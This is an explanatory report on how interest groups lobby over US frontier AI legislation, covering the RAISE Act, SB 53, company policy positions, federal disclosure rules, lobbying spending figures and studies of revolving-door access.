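# Lobbying on AI policy: how organised interest groups work and what they have changed in the rules for frontier models

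## What lobbying is and who lobbies on frontier AI

Lobbying is communication meant to influence a law, rule or other government decision. Most of it comes from interest groups, which are organisations that try to influence public policy without running for office. They include companies, trade associations (bodies that companies fund to speak for their industry), unions and advocacy groups. Disclosure laws define lobbying more narrowly, so much of what people ordinarily call lobbying never appears in a public register.

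Inside lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers, officials and their staff. Outside lobbying puts pressure on them via the public, through constituent calls, advertising or open letters. Large campaigns usually combine the two. When New York considered an AI safety bill in 2025, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, hired lobbying firms in Albany. It also bought advertisements on Google and Facebook, some of which gave readers a form letter to send to the governor, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

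Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold for regulating them, and have mostly used training compute, the developer's revenue, or both. California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Very few companies meet these thresholds, yet AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

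### One bill, from first draft to signature

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sent a draft of his bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, to the leading AI companies in 2024 and a second draft that December, before introducing it. Some replied in detail. Others, Bores told Transformer, offered no edits and later spent money to defeat the bill. He singled out venture capital groups in California. At the drafting stage, a lobbyist deals with the sponsor, the sponsor's aides and the lawyers who write the text, and can ask for almost anything, such as a higher threshold, a looser definition or the removal of a whole section. Changes are easier to win then because nobody has yet defended the wording in public.

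In Congress, sponsors often invite such requests by publishing a discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one in June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the legal institute LawAI. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject.

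After a bill is introduced, it goes to committee, where most bills die. The chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, so supporters ask the chair to schedule these and opponents ask for a delay. Members can offer amendments, and lobbyists suggest wording to them. Legislators can add a provision and remove it within weeks. California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require hiring an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

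Both chambers must then pass the same text. Party leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and a lobbyist can ask them to schedule a vote or to let the session end without one. Lobbyists ask ordinary members to vote yes or no, or to propose a last amendment. A group that loses in one chamber can try again in the other. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one.

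A governor or president makes the last decision on a bill. In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill in exchange for a chapter amendment, a negotiated change that the legislature then passes as a second law. The legislature passed RAISE in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, which gave opponents half a year to ask her for a veto or, failing that, weaker terms. A president can only accept or reject the whole bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Interest groups that want the White House to change a federal bill therefore have to get its staff involved before the final votes.

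Statutes often leave details to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. Interest groups can meet agency staff before the proposal, file comments on it, and sue over the final rule.

### The provisions in dispute

Seven provisions account for most of the argument over frontier bills.

- Safety framework: a developer must write and publish an account of how it tests for and limits severe risks. CSIS found this duty in all nine sets of rules, so the argument has moved to how much force it carries. The RAISE text that the legislature passed also barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".
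- Incident reports: a developer must tell the government when something goes badly wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). RAISE sets a deadline of 72 hours. California and Illinois allow 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
- Outside audits: an independent body checks the developer. A procedural audit covers only whether the company followed its own framework, while a substantive audit measures the model and its safeguards against an external standard. Illinois makes outside audits compulsory; California requires developers only to disclose whether they used one.
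- Liability: the law settles who pays when a model causes harm. Companies and their critics argue chiefly over safe harbours, clauses that shield a developer from lawsuits if it complied with the safety rules.
- Whistleblower protection: an employer may not punish staff who report dangers to the authorities. Stricter versions also require an anonymous internal channel and forbid contracts that silence employees.
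- Power to block a release: an agency or a court can keep a model off the market. The Obernolte-Trahan draft relies on licensed private verifiers; if one finds a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general can ask a court to stop it, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.
- Preemption: federal law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules. The same draft would do this for three years.

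All seven depend on whom the law covers, so a change of threshold can free a company from all of them. An earlier version of RAISE applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. That version would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue. The final text instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

### The groups and what they ask for

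*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five large companies and found that they differed most on whether to slow or stop frontier development.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes furthest in asking for regulation. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks for published safety frameworks, a 15-day deadline for incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular review by an independent evaluator. It also wants a way to "block or deter" dangerous models and gives lawmakers a range of options, from an agency that can forbid deployment to one that must first go to court. It opposes preemption unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as its own proposal, and it rejects any safe harbour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since also called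 for speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but he rules out a pause.

However, a company's published position can differ from the text it gives lawmakers. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the reply and rejected it. The company then said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic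 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI wants a single national standard and is willing to build it through state laws. OpenAI (2026) supports the California, New York and Illinois laws, asks Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models, and favours preemption of state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts the common core. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that, under OpenAI's June blueprint, the federal evaluator could not stop a release and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

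By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory evaluation "gates" before deployment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported. The same article raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to make regulation serve its own interests. The argument is that a large laboratory already does most of what OpenAI proposed, while a smaller rival would have to build a department to comply. The state laws exempt small firms through revenue thresholds, which weakens this objection, but OpenAI's proposal would tie the duties to a model's capability instead. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives his own money to a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules.

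The large platform companies, which build models alongside much bigger businesses, do not agree with one another either. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency, with company representatives on its board. Before a major release, developers would attest to this body that they had followed their own frameworks. Auditors would check this once a year, give the company a chance to fix any problems, and file their final report confidentially. Walker (2026), Google's head of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. For Microsoft's position, Pielemeier and colleagues relied on an older document, a 2023 blueprint that went further than Google's proposal by calling for licences to deploy powerful models.

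Meta rejects review before release. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the United States could lose its lead under any policy that slows American releases "even by a month". Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff, so that officials could secure critical systems while training continued. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also promised to give Meta's independent board the power to approve the company's release criteria, which would leave the check inside the company.

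Chip makers have few duties under the state laws, which bind model developers. But Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, lists Nvidia, Dell and Samsung beside Google among companies lobbying Congress to preempt state AI rules. This is Shaw's description, not the firms' own, but they have a clear interest because their sales slow when their customers do. Venture capital firms have a similar stake through the start-ups they own. The American Innovators Network told New Yorkers that overregulation could eliminate thousands of technology jobs. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto RAISE, and the latter wrote that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale".

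AI safety groups assume that companies will not restrain themselves, so they press for outside checks and binding limits. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on their precautions, reported in 2025 that only three of seven firms had done substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. Safety groups criticise allies as well as opponents. One told Roll Call that the Obernolte-Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and safety advocates led the criticism of Anthropic's bill.

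Consumer groups, civil rights groups and unions lobby on frontier AI because of other concerns. Labour groups backed RAISE, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names unions and consumer advocates in its account of the opposition to the House draft. Preemption matters to these groups because a broadly worded clause could override state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Civil rights groups have less to gain from the frontier bills themselves, because none of the American bills that CSIS studied covers violations of fundamental rights. The European Union's code for general-purpose models does cover them.

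### Why a few firms organise more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the size of a group affects its power. When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose the win is worth V to the whole group, one member receives a fraction F of that value, and the campaign costs C. That member will pay for the campaign alone if F × V is greater than C.

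Suppose, using invented figures, that dropping an audit requirement would save five developers $10 million each, or $50 million in total, and that a campaign to drop it costs $2 million. Any one of the five would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. Suppose also that the audits are worth $300 million in total to 300 million residents, or one dollar each. The public would lose six times what the firms would save, but nobody would spend $2 million, or even an afternoon, to protect one dollar. Frontier AI closely fits the first half of this example, in which a few firms each have much to gain, because it has roughly five leading laboratories. The theory does not imply that the five want the same thing, and they clearly disagree about the power to block a release.

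Large groups have ways around the problem. Olson pointed to benefits that only members receive, which allow a union to collect dues and use them to lobby. A foundation can also fund an advocacy group whose beneficiaries would never have paid for it. CSIS notes that some of the groups active on both the European and American rules share philanthropic funders.

Angry voters, by contrast, don't weigh their small financial stake against the time it takes to act. Once enough voters care about an issue, politicians have their own reasons to take it up, so the public gets an advocate without having to organise. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders preparing to take over Congress joined calls for legislation after the November 2026 elections, in which voters showed they were "unhappy about AI". Earlier, in New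 York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes's bill to protect children online became law despite opposition from social media companies. Gounardes, also a sponsor of RAISE, said that was the last time he had seen lobbying as intense as the lobbying over RAISE.

Voters' anger can force a legislature to act on AI, but it does not settle details such as whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report an accident, and few voters will ever call a committee office about them.

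## Hired lobbyists: what must be disclosed and what the figures show

Most people who call committee offices about a reporting deadline are paid to do it. In Washington, they work either in-house for a company, union or advocacy group or at a lobbying firm with many clients. Journalists call these firms K Street, after the street where many had offices. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes both kinds of employer report to Congress every three months, and almost every published figure on federal AI lobbying comes from those reports.

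### Who has to register

Under the Act, a lobbyist is someone who works for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a call, meeting, letter or email to a covered official about a law, a rule or another government decision. Research and preparation for these contacts also count towards the 20%.

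The test can exempt firms that do lobby. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the reports, gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials. The other spends 25% but never contacts any officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays it.

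An organisation with in-house lobbyists also need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less. These amounts took effect in January 2025 and change with inflation every four years, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). Everyone else has 45 days to register. For a nonprofit whose staff lobby occasionally, that period can begin when an employee contacts an official for the second time, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025).

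Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, the heads of agencies and many political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a developer can discuss test methods with a government scientist without making a lobbying contact. Chief executives seldom count as lobbyists, because a few trips to the Senate each year take up far less than a fifth of their time. A registered company must still include the cost of those trips in its lobbying total.

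### What a quarterly report contains

A lobbying firm reports its income from each client, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses. Each quarterly report gives a single total, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the general issue areas, the specific bills and topics, the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names.

A lobbyist's first report for a client must also list any covered government post from the previous 20 years. Legilist, a site that republishes the official data, lists eight people who have lobbied for Anthropic in-house, all of whom had held such a post. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, estimated that 21% of quarterly reports included lobbyists who had not properly disclosed their past posts as required.

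Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a typical example. It lists seven lobbyists, seven issue areas, from defence to health care, and a dozen numbered bills. One entry reads "S.1705 - Chip Security Act; provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". The form does not require filers to state a position, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic wanted the bill passed, amended or defeated. The Obernolte-Trahan draft came out during the same quarter and is not listed, but any conversation about it would fit under a line about "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

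Filers also do not have to break down their spending by issue. Anthropic spent almost $2 million that quarter, when it had other urgent business besides frontier legislation. In June, Commerce Department export controls took the company's models offline and led to hurried negotiations, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company was also still in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. The $2 million covers all of these issues, so nobody outside the company can tell how much was spent on safety rules.

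The Act does not cover grassroots lobbying, so a company need not report what it spends on advertisements urging voters to call their senators. It also does not cover strategic advice from advisers who make no lobbying contacts for the client. Ian Kalin, chief executive of the defence company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*) that the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners helps his company with its message on AI. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees are not public.

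The federal totals also exclude state lobbying, as Munis (2026) pointed out in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI were backing rival bills in Illinois on the duties and liability of frontier developers.

Enforcement is slow. The Secretary and the Clerk cannot punish anyone, so they refer missing reports to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. GAO counted 3,566 such referrals from 2015 to 2024, and about 63% were still pending at the end of that period.

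### How the EU and California differ

The European Parliament, Council and Commission jointly run the EU Transparency Register. It relies on withholding access instead of on fines. Commissioners and senior officials should meet only registered lobbyists, and an organisation must register before its staff can get passes to the Parliament. The register covers more kinds of work than the American one, including public campaigns, position papers and draft amendments, but its figures are less precise. A company estimates its yearly lobbying spending within a band, while a non-commercial group gives its total budget and main funders instead. The Commission partly makes up for this by publishing its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, including the date and subject, whereas members of the US Congress have no similar duty.

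California's Political Reform Act requires quarterly reports that list bills but, like the federal form, need not give the filer's position on them. Unlike the federal law, it counts payments for urging other people to contact state officials. An organisation that spends $5,000 in a quarter on influencing state decisions must report even if it employs no lobbyist. Spending on an advertising campaign against a state AI bill would therefore appear in California's records, but federal filings would not show the same campaign against a federal bill. California also bans fees that depend on the outcome of the lobbying, which the federal disclosure law leaves to other laws.

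### What the companies report

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, tracks six large companies in AI. The table gives their federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. The first two columns come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the third quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta at $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, so Alphabet and Microsoft spent less. The joint figure for the other three comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). It is probably too high, as the next part explains.

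| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 4.1 | 5.3 | under 5.9 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | under 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | part of a joint 7.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | part of a joint 7.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | part of a joint 7.5 |

The platform companies still spend the most, but the laboratories' spending is growing much faster. Anthropic reported $360,000 for the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to about $1 million over the same period, while Meta's fell by about $900,000. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and almost exactly the same amount a year later.

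Meta's total is a poor measure of lobbying on frontier AI, because its lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic's is a better one, since nearly everything it lobbies on involves AI in some way. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both of the first two quarters of 2026. It is the laboratory that spends most on lobbying and also the one that asks for the most regulation, whatever the merits of the bill it circulated. This contradicts a common complaint about these figures, made by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action. He told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

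Issue One counted 307 lobbyists for the six companies in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, or about two for every three members of Congress. Alphabet's count rose from 88 to 111, a larger increase than the whole group's. In each quarter, about 30 of the lobbyists worked for outside firms that had at least two of the six companies as clients. The counts don't measure hours, so someone who works on AI policy every day counts the same as someone who made two calls about data centres.

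More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that analysed the lobbying filings (cited in Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Many of the lobbyists' clients do not make AI, and some want tighter rules for the companies that do. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect music copyright, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government found that this rivalled Nvidia's spending on outside firms. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also paid $1 million, more than three times as much as in 2024.

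### Why published totals disagree

An organisation that files its own reports must include what it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a trade association that spends $10,000 on its own lobbying and pays a firm another $7,000. Leaving rounding aside, the association would report $17,000 and the firm $7,000. Adding the two reports gives $24,000, which counts the firm's $7,000 twice.

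Something similar seems to have happened with Anthropic. The data service Legis1 put the company's cumulative federal lobbying spending at $4.94 million as of the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's own reports up to then, as listed by Legilist, add up to $3.01 million, and three outside firms had received $1.02 million. The remaining $0.91 million is exactly the amount in Anthropic's original report for the second quarter of 2025, which the company replaced with an amended report for $0.92 million. Legis1 therefore seems to have added the outside firms' fees to Anthropic's reported spending and counted the second quarter twice.

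A small part of those fees belongs in the total, because Anthropic filed no reports of its own before 2024. It spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). Adding that to the company's reports gives about $3.2 million, roughly a third less than the published figure. The Examiner's quarterly figures have a similar problem. It gives $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, but Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000.

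The same mistake would explain the POGO figure. POGO put lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, which is $1.7 million, or 38%, more than the $4.42 million the three companies reported. The Examiner's figure for Anthropic in late 2025 was 31% above the company's own, so outside fees could plausibly account for most of the gap, though only the outside firms' reports for the quarter could prove it.

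The 23% rise may still be about right, because this kind of error affects both quarters. Applying that rise to the companies' own reports would put their third-quarter spending at about $5.4 million, less than Meta's alone.

Subsidiaries can also make lobbying figures hard to compare. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reported $5.3 million for Alphabet, its parent. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, so the higher figure probably covers more of them. The Issue One analysis put spending by 11 companies and their trade associations at $41.8 million for January to June, but its subheading misleadingly gave that total for April to June alone, which would double the apparent rate of spending.

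Bloomberg Government put spending on AI lobbying in 2025 at almost $130 million. To avoid double counting, it included only the income of outside firms, so the total leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists. But it includes money spent on other issues, because the whole fee counts if a report mentions AI, even when the client paid mostly for work on taxes or trade. The search terms included "robotics", "big data" and "autonomous vehicles", so the total also covers a carmaker's lobbying on self-driving cars.

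The series can't simply be extended into 2026, because the newer figures are inconsistent with the older ones. Bloomberg Government called the $37.2 million spent in the last quarter of 2025 a record. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, then reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record. Bloomberg Government must have changed its method or its data between the two reports, which partly explains the apparent jump of $16 million in three months.

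### Trade associations

A company can also lobby through a trade association. The company pays dues, the association's board or a committee of members decides on a position, and the association's staff present it to lawmakers. The association then reports the lobbying under its own name. TechNet, which represents technology companies, reported $440,000 for the second quarter of 2026, and NetChoice reported $60,000. Neither figure includes state lobbying, such as NetChoice's request for a veto of RAISE.

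The disclosure rules rarely connect a member to its association's lobbying. An association must list a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or supervising it, for example by helping to choose the lobbyists. Paying dues, attending a general meeting or answering a questionnaire does not count as taking an active part. The association can leave even an active member off the form if it names that member on its website, unless the member controls a substantial share of the lobbying, which the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House put at about 20%. The form has no space for how much each listed American member paid.

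The page on cars in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists two bills on self-driving vehicles, some draft legislation and eight lobbyists. It names no carmaker or software company, although some of them presumably cared a great deal about the wording of the legislation.

Lobbying through an association lets a company avoid opposing a popular bill in public. The company can praise the bill's aims, or stay silent, while its association asks for a veto. But the association's members have to agree on what to ask for. The leading laboratories disagree about audits and about who may block a release, so an association that includes several of them will find it easier to campaign on something they share, such as a dislike of having 50 different state laws. Associations with a single purpose, such as the Data Center Coalition, avoid this problem. The coalition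 spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

### Unions, safety groups and the limits on charities

Unions and AI safety groups that meet the thresholds file the same quarterly reports as companies, but their totals are hard to compare with companies' totals. A union's total covers lobbying on wages, pensions and trade as well as AI. A charity may choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. A company that uses the Disclosure Act's own definition leaves most of that work out of its total. Two groups could therefore each report $200,000 after doing very different amounts of work in Washington. A small safety group might not have to report, either because it spends less than $16,000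 a quarter or because none of its staff spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying.

Charities also face a limit on lobbying that companies, unions and trade associations do not. Many research and advocacy groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct what they give. In return, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what these groups do, and they may not support or oppose candidates at all. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", so cautious charities lobby less than they could.

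A charity can get a number by choosing a different test, in section 501(h). Its limit then depends on how much it spends in a year on its charitable purposes:

- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total limit of $1 million

A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000 on lobbying. It may spend no more than a quarter of that, $62,500, on appeals that urge the public to contact lawmakers about a bill. It owes a 25% tax on any spending above these limits, and it can lose its tax exemption if it exceeds them by more than half over a four-year period.

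Meta spent about $66,000 a day on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, this charity would reach its yearly limit in less than four days. Even a charity with the highest limit under this test, $1 million, could match Meta's spending for only about 15 days.

The tax code's limits on lobbying by charities cover only attempts to influence legislation, so a charity can publish balanced research on a bill, answer a committee's written request for technical advice, or comment on an agency's proposed rule without using any of its allowance. Private foundations have stricter rules and may not earmark grants for lobbying, but they can give general support to charities that lobby.

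A group that wants to lobby without a limit can organise under section 501(c)(4) instead, as a social welfare organisation. It may make lobbying its main activity and do some election work. Some groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). For example, the Center for AI Safety is a charity that does research, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies. The two must keep separate accounts, and donors to the Action Fund cannot deduct their gifts, so money for lobbying is harder to raise than money for research.

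## How meetings, information and draft text change a bill

Most of the spending disclosed in lobbying reports pays for ordinary office work. Lobbyists find out who will decide on a bill, get a meeting, explain the client's case and suggest wording for it. Later they count votes and try to change whatever the client still dislikes.

### Finding out who decides

A few people usually control a bill: its sponsor, the committee chair, the party leaders who schedule votes and the aides who advise them. A lobbyist starts by working out what each of them wants and whom they listen to. At this stage, control over the text or the timetable matters more than a single vote.

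The technology industry used a trip in May 2026 to reach congressional aides who could influence the text of federal AI legislation and its support in both parties. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is the trade association ITI, flew a dozen aides to Austin, Texas, late that month for three days of site visits, meals and talks by executives of firms such as Dell, Google and Nvidia. According to Shaw, the guests included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the majority whip, who rounds up Republican votes. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also went.

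Four days after the aides came home, Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft. Its three-year bar on new state AI rules matched a priority of ITI, whose chief executive praised the draft. But at 269 pages, the draft was too long to have been written in those four days, and Obernolte had been working on the subject for months. The draft also required safety audits twice a year, although ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. The trip probably mattered more for what came next, because aides who would soon have to explain the draft to their bosses and suggest changes had just spent three days with companies that wanted federal law to override state rules.

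### Getting the meeting

Members of Congress get far more meeting requests than they can accept, so schedulers decline many and send others to junior staff. A lobbyist who used to work in the office has a better chance of getting a meeting. Critics call the movement of people between government and lobbying the revolving door. Of 198 members of Congress who left office between 1998 and 2004, 86 became registered lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress*.

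Senate rules stop former senators from lobbying their old colleagues for two years, but many join firms where they can advise clients in the meantime, as The Nation's *Six Months After Leaving Office, Most US Senators Already Land Corporate Boards* reported. *Shadow Lobbyists* (D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10–20% when a former congressional official joined without registering as a lobbyist.

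Lobbyists often argue that clients pay for their expertise and not their contacts. The two are hard to separate, because someone who has spent ten years in a senator's office has both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once been Senate aides after the senator they had worked for left office. These lobbyists kept their expertise but lost a contact in the Senate. Their revenue fell by 24% immediately and stayed lower for a long time, and the drop was larger if the senator had been senior.

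*“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (2010), an earlier account by the same economists, put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The loss also appeared when senators left unexpectedly, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), so a slow decline in the careers of both senator and lobbyist is unlikely to explain it. But these figures measure what clients will pay for access, and clients may overestimate what it gets them.

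Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the roles of connections and expertise in lobbying, using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When politicians in Congress moved to new committees, their connected lobbyists tended to start lobbying on the new committees' issues, so a health lobbyist might take up defence.

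Lobbying firms also reported 8–10% more income from a client when the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the issue, but only 3–5% more when it included a relevant specialist. When an issue got more attention in Congress, specialists did not earn more, because lobbyists from other fields moved in. Something similar may have happened with AI, given how many lobbyists now work on it.

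A donation is only a rough sign of a relationship, and donors may differ from other people in many ways. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) addressed this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices all belonged to members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In every district, the people who wanted to attend were local CREDO Action members who had donated to political campaigns.

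Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one from each group at random. CREDO's emails described the visitors as "active political donors" to the chosen offices and as "concerned constituents" to the others. The emails were otherwise the same and did not mention who had received the donations.

| Most senior person the office offered | Constituents (127 offices) | Donors (64 offices) |
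|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but far more likely to get one with somebody senior. The percentages are based on small numbers of offices. Eight offered donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, and three offered constituents the same. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the gap for members alone is less certain (p = 0.07). The experiment could not show whether meetings changed policy, because the House never voted on the bill and only nine members cosponsored it during the study.

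### The briefing and the wording

A lobbyist may have half an hour with an aide who covers AI along with many other subjects. The lobbyist explains how the bill would affect the client and suggests a remedy. The aide quickly learns about the issue and who is likely to object, while the lobbyist learns what worries the member and which arguments the other side has been using.

The aide often can't check what the lobbyist says. Only a developer knows how long its engineers need to investigate a suspected theft of model weights, for example, so an aide can't easily dispute its claim that a reporting deadline is impossible. Outright lies are risky because lobbyists return to the same offices for years, and even a reputation for shading the truth can cost them access, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) note in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. Leaving out inconvenient facts is safer, though an aide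 can protect against this by calling a group on the other side, if one has the staff to answer.

Lobbyists also bring draft text, because an aide can do more with a finished amendment than with a complaint. Suppose a bill tells developers to report an incident "within 72 hours". A company could propose "within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred". The deadline is still 72 hours, but it now starts only when the company decides that an incident has occurred. The sponsor gets text that a lawyer has already checked and may face one fewer opponent, but could accept the change without noticing that it weakens the rule.

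Lawmakers also take speeches from lobbyists. Bertrand and colleagues cite a press report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements more than a dozen House members made about health care reform.

Draft text can also embarrass the group that wrote it if it leaks. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, critics could compare it clause by clause with the company's public proposals. They would have found it much harder to criticise a vague request for "sensible rules" made in a private meeting.

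### Model legislation

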